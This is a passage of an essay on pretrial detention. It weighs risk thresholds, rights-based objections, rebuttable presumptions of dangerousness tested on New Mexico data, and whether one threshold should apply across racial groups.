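The principle covers only general dangerousness, not flight or threats against witnesses, because only someone with a pending case can skip trial or obstruct it. Under the principle, a court may still use a pending charge as evidence of risk, as the PSA does, but it may not treat the charge as a separate reason to accept a lower threshold.

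Some scholars argue that a person who commits a crime forfeits part of their protection against restraint, or knowingly accepts restraint as one of the consequences. Mayson replies that a defendant has only been accused, and that fewer than 70% of felony arrests lead to a conviction. If the state jails people because they are guilty, it should have to prove their guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These scholars could accept a lower standard of proof for a short detention, but they would need to say which charges count, how strong the evidence must be and how much restraint each charge permits. Mayson knew of no court system that had settled these questions.

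Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue that the state has a special responsibility for people already in its custody. If it releases a dangerous defendant who then hurts someone, it has contributed to the harm. But Mayson points out that the state also releases jurors after keeping them apart from the public during a trial, and nobody blames it if one of them commits an assault a week later. The state had no right to keep holding the juror, and whether it has a right to keep holding the defendant is the question at issue, so custody alone cannot settle it.

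An arrest makes detention cheaper because the state has already found the person. Mayson's dollar example allows $900 for arresting each person who has not been charged, which raises the threshold from 33.6% for defendants to 34.4% for everyone else. The difference is too small for any current tool to detect.

Another argument is that guilty people lose nothing by being detained, because courts subtract the time from their sentences. Mayson estimates that this could apply to only about 6% of defendants, since most do not go to prison, and courts cannot know in advance which defendants it will apply to. Ferzan, in *The Trouble with Time Served*, adds that people who are acquitted or whose cases are dismissed get nothing back, and that the credit lets the state avoid the full cost of detention.

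Unlike other preventive detention, detention before trial can also lead to a conviction that would not otherwise have happened. Mayson and two colleagues studied people detained on misdemeanor charges in Harris County, Texas, and found that among those who pleaded guilty, about 17% would not have been convicted if they had been free. This makes detention more harmful to defendants, so the threshold for detaining them should be higher.

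These replies make a good case that a pending charge should not by itself lower the threshold, but they don't establish what the threshold is. Someone who accepted the parity principle could even conclude that the state should detain the people at the licence office. Governments already detain some people without a criminal charge, for example by quarantining them or committing them for serious mental illness. Based on current law, Mayson suggests that the minimum should be a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. That minimum would rule out detaining someone because of a high score on a tool that predicts arrests of any kind.

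### Rights and numbers

Many critics reject this calculation because they think no probability is high enough to justify jailing a responsible adult for a crime that has not happened. On this view, a person awaiting trial has a right to choose not to commit the crime, and a court that jails them for the benefit of others takes that choice away. *Salerno* rejected the broadest legal version of this claim but did not settle the moral one.

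Baughman (2023), in *Taming Dangerousness*, argues that the Constitution supports an almost universal right to liberty before trial, based on the rights to due process, equal protection and a lawyer, and on protection from excessive bail. Baughman argues that judges and reformers have focused on danger and neglected these rights, while pretrial detention in the states has risen by 433% since 1970.

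One of Baughman's examples is Bethany Edmond, a homeless woman arrested for three misdemeanors. The court set bail at $1,500, though she had only 36 cents, and did not give her a lawyer. In jail she slept on the floor, went without important medication, and was separated from her young children. Even with an accurate estimate of her risk, she would still have had no lawyer and no money for bail.

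A court's estimate of how dangerous someone is can conflict with the right to a jury, because the court may rely on what the police say the person did, before any jury has decided whether it happened. Baughman would prohibit judges from deciding such facts before trial, which could rule out some predictions even if they were accurate.

A supporter of numerical thresholds can accept all these rights and still want a number. Judges already weigh danger, and a judge who never states a probability is hard to challenge. The number could be a minimum, so that no court could detain anyone below it, while people above it would keep every other protection. But judges might come to treat the minimum as a reason to detain everyone above it. Even if a statute prohibited this, a judge with a few minutes for each case might still do it.

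Stevenson and Mayson want laws to specify what probability of what type of harm, over what period, justifies detention, and to forbid detention if something less restrictive would reduce the risk enough. They argue that courts detain far too many people even by the balancing test in current law, though they do not claim that this test is the right moral standard.

### Rules that presume danger

Supporters of broader detention start with the victims of released defendants. R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* reports that judges wrongly release about half of the highest-risk defendants. It also warns that absolute safety would require restricting a much larger number of people who pose no serious threat.

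Some jurisdictions deal with this danger through a **rebuttable presumption**. The court assumes that certain defendants are dangerous, and the defence must persuade it otherwise. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023) lists several. The District of Columbia's rule covers people who had a firearm with them or close by when police arrested them, New Jersey's covers murder and other crimes that carry life imprisonment, and Maryland's covers "drug kingpins". California passed a law in 2018 with a presumption against anyone "assessed as high risk", so whoever set the cutoff for "high" would have decided which defendants had to prove that they were safe. Voters repealed the law in 2020.

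Moore and colleagues tested such rules on the records of more than 15,000 people charged with felonies and released in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, over four years. Prosecutors there have to prove that a defendant is dangerous. For each presumption, the researchers identified the released people it would have covered and checked what they did before trial. The rules were based on the current charge, past convictions, missed court dates and violations of release conditions, and some came from recent bills in the state legislature.

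Under each of these rules, at most 5% of the people covered were charged with a new violent felony, and between 71% and 90% had no new charge. The broadest proposals, such as detaining everyone charged with a violent felony, were little better than picking released defendants at random. The PSA did slightly better. Among people with its highest risk score and the violence flag, 7% were charged with a new violent felony and 71% had no new charge.

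These results are relevant to lawmakers' decision because a presumption would mainly affect people whom courts now release. But the researchers counted everyone a rule would cover, including people who would overcome the presumption and be released. If judges were good at identifying the safest people, those left in jail would be more dangerous than these figures suggest. The researchers also counted only crimes that led to charges.

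A spokesperson for New Mexico's governor replied that the study included nearly 100 defendants with new violent felony charges, and that each represented a victim and a family. That harm matters, but the reply leaves out the people who would be jailed to prevent it. At 20 detentions for each violent felony prevented, a presumption of detention would have to jail about 2,000 people to prevent 100. If each spent 115 days in jail, about the average time defendants were free in the statewide New Mexico study, preventing one violent felony would take 2,300 days in jail. The rule would pass the balancing test only if the average violent felony was worse than six years in jail. Many people would accept that for murder, but the survey suggests few would for an assault.

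In 2022, Chicago's mayor complained that judges were releasing too many people charged with violent crimes. She argued that these people are guilty because prosecutors bring charges only when they have proof beyond reasonable doubt. If that were the reason for jailing them, the detention would be punishment before trial, which *Salerno* forbids. Guilt would not prove that they are dangerous either, since most of the people these rules cover had no new charge.

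Judges have their own reasons to prefer detention. According to UVA Law's episode with Stevenson, a serious crime by someone released can bring a judge bad press or even cost them their job, whereas nobody can identify a detained person who would have stayed out of trouble. A rule that presumes danger relieves judges of some of this pressure by making detention the default. A published minimum risk for detention could also relieve some of it, by making release the default below that level.

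### Should one threshold apply to every racial group?

The formula's threshold rises with the harm of detention, so if jail does more harm to the average member of one racial group, a strict cost-benefit calculation would give that group a higher threshold. Suppose 20 days in jail does 25% more harm in group B than in group A, perhaps because more of its members would lose their jobs. With the other figures from the earlier example unchanged, the threshold is 25% for group A and 31% for group B. A judge following these thresholds would detain a group A defendant with a 28% risk but release a group B defendant with the same risk.

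The case for separate thresholds is that a single one would impose more harm than it prevents on some members of group B. The survey does not rule this out. People of different races gave similar answers, but the survey measured how bad they thought jail would be for themselves, not the effect on neighbourhoods where many residents are already in jail. Long thought extra detention might do more damage in those neighbourhoods. Inquest's essay leaves open whether policy should account for demographic differences in harm.

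The first argument for a single threshold is that equal treatment requires courts to restrict people at the same probability of harm, whatever their race. The average harm jail does to a group is also a poor guide to what it would do to one person. A man in group A with three children and a steady job may lose more than a man in group B with neither. Thresholds that explicitly differ by race would also probably fail strict scrutiny.

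Crime may also harm some groups more than others. If people in group B's neighbourhoods also suffer 25% more from each assault, and most victims of group B defendants live there, the two differences cancel out and the threshold returns to 25%. Anyone who raises the threshold because detention harms a community more must also consider whether crime does too.

A court could instead use one formula for everyone and estimate the harm to each defendant. If detention would do a single parent 50% more harm than it would do a defendant whose threshold is 25%, the parent's threshold would be 37.5%. This would give more protection to people whom detention would harm more, without a rule based on race. But it would make jail easier to justify for people with no job, home or family to lose, and if those people were more often Black, it could widen the racial gap in detention. A court could limit that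 effect by setting a minimum value for anyone's liberty and letting personal circumstances raise the threshold but not lower it.
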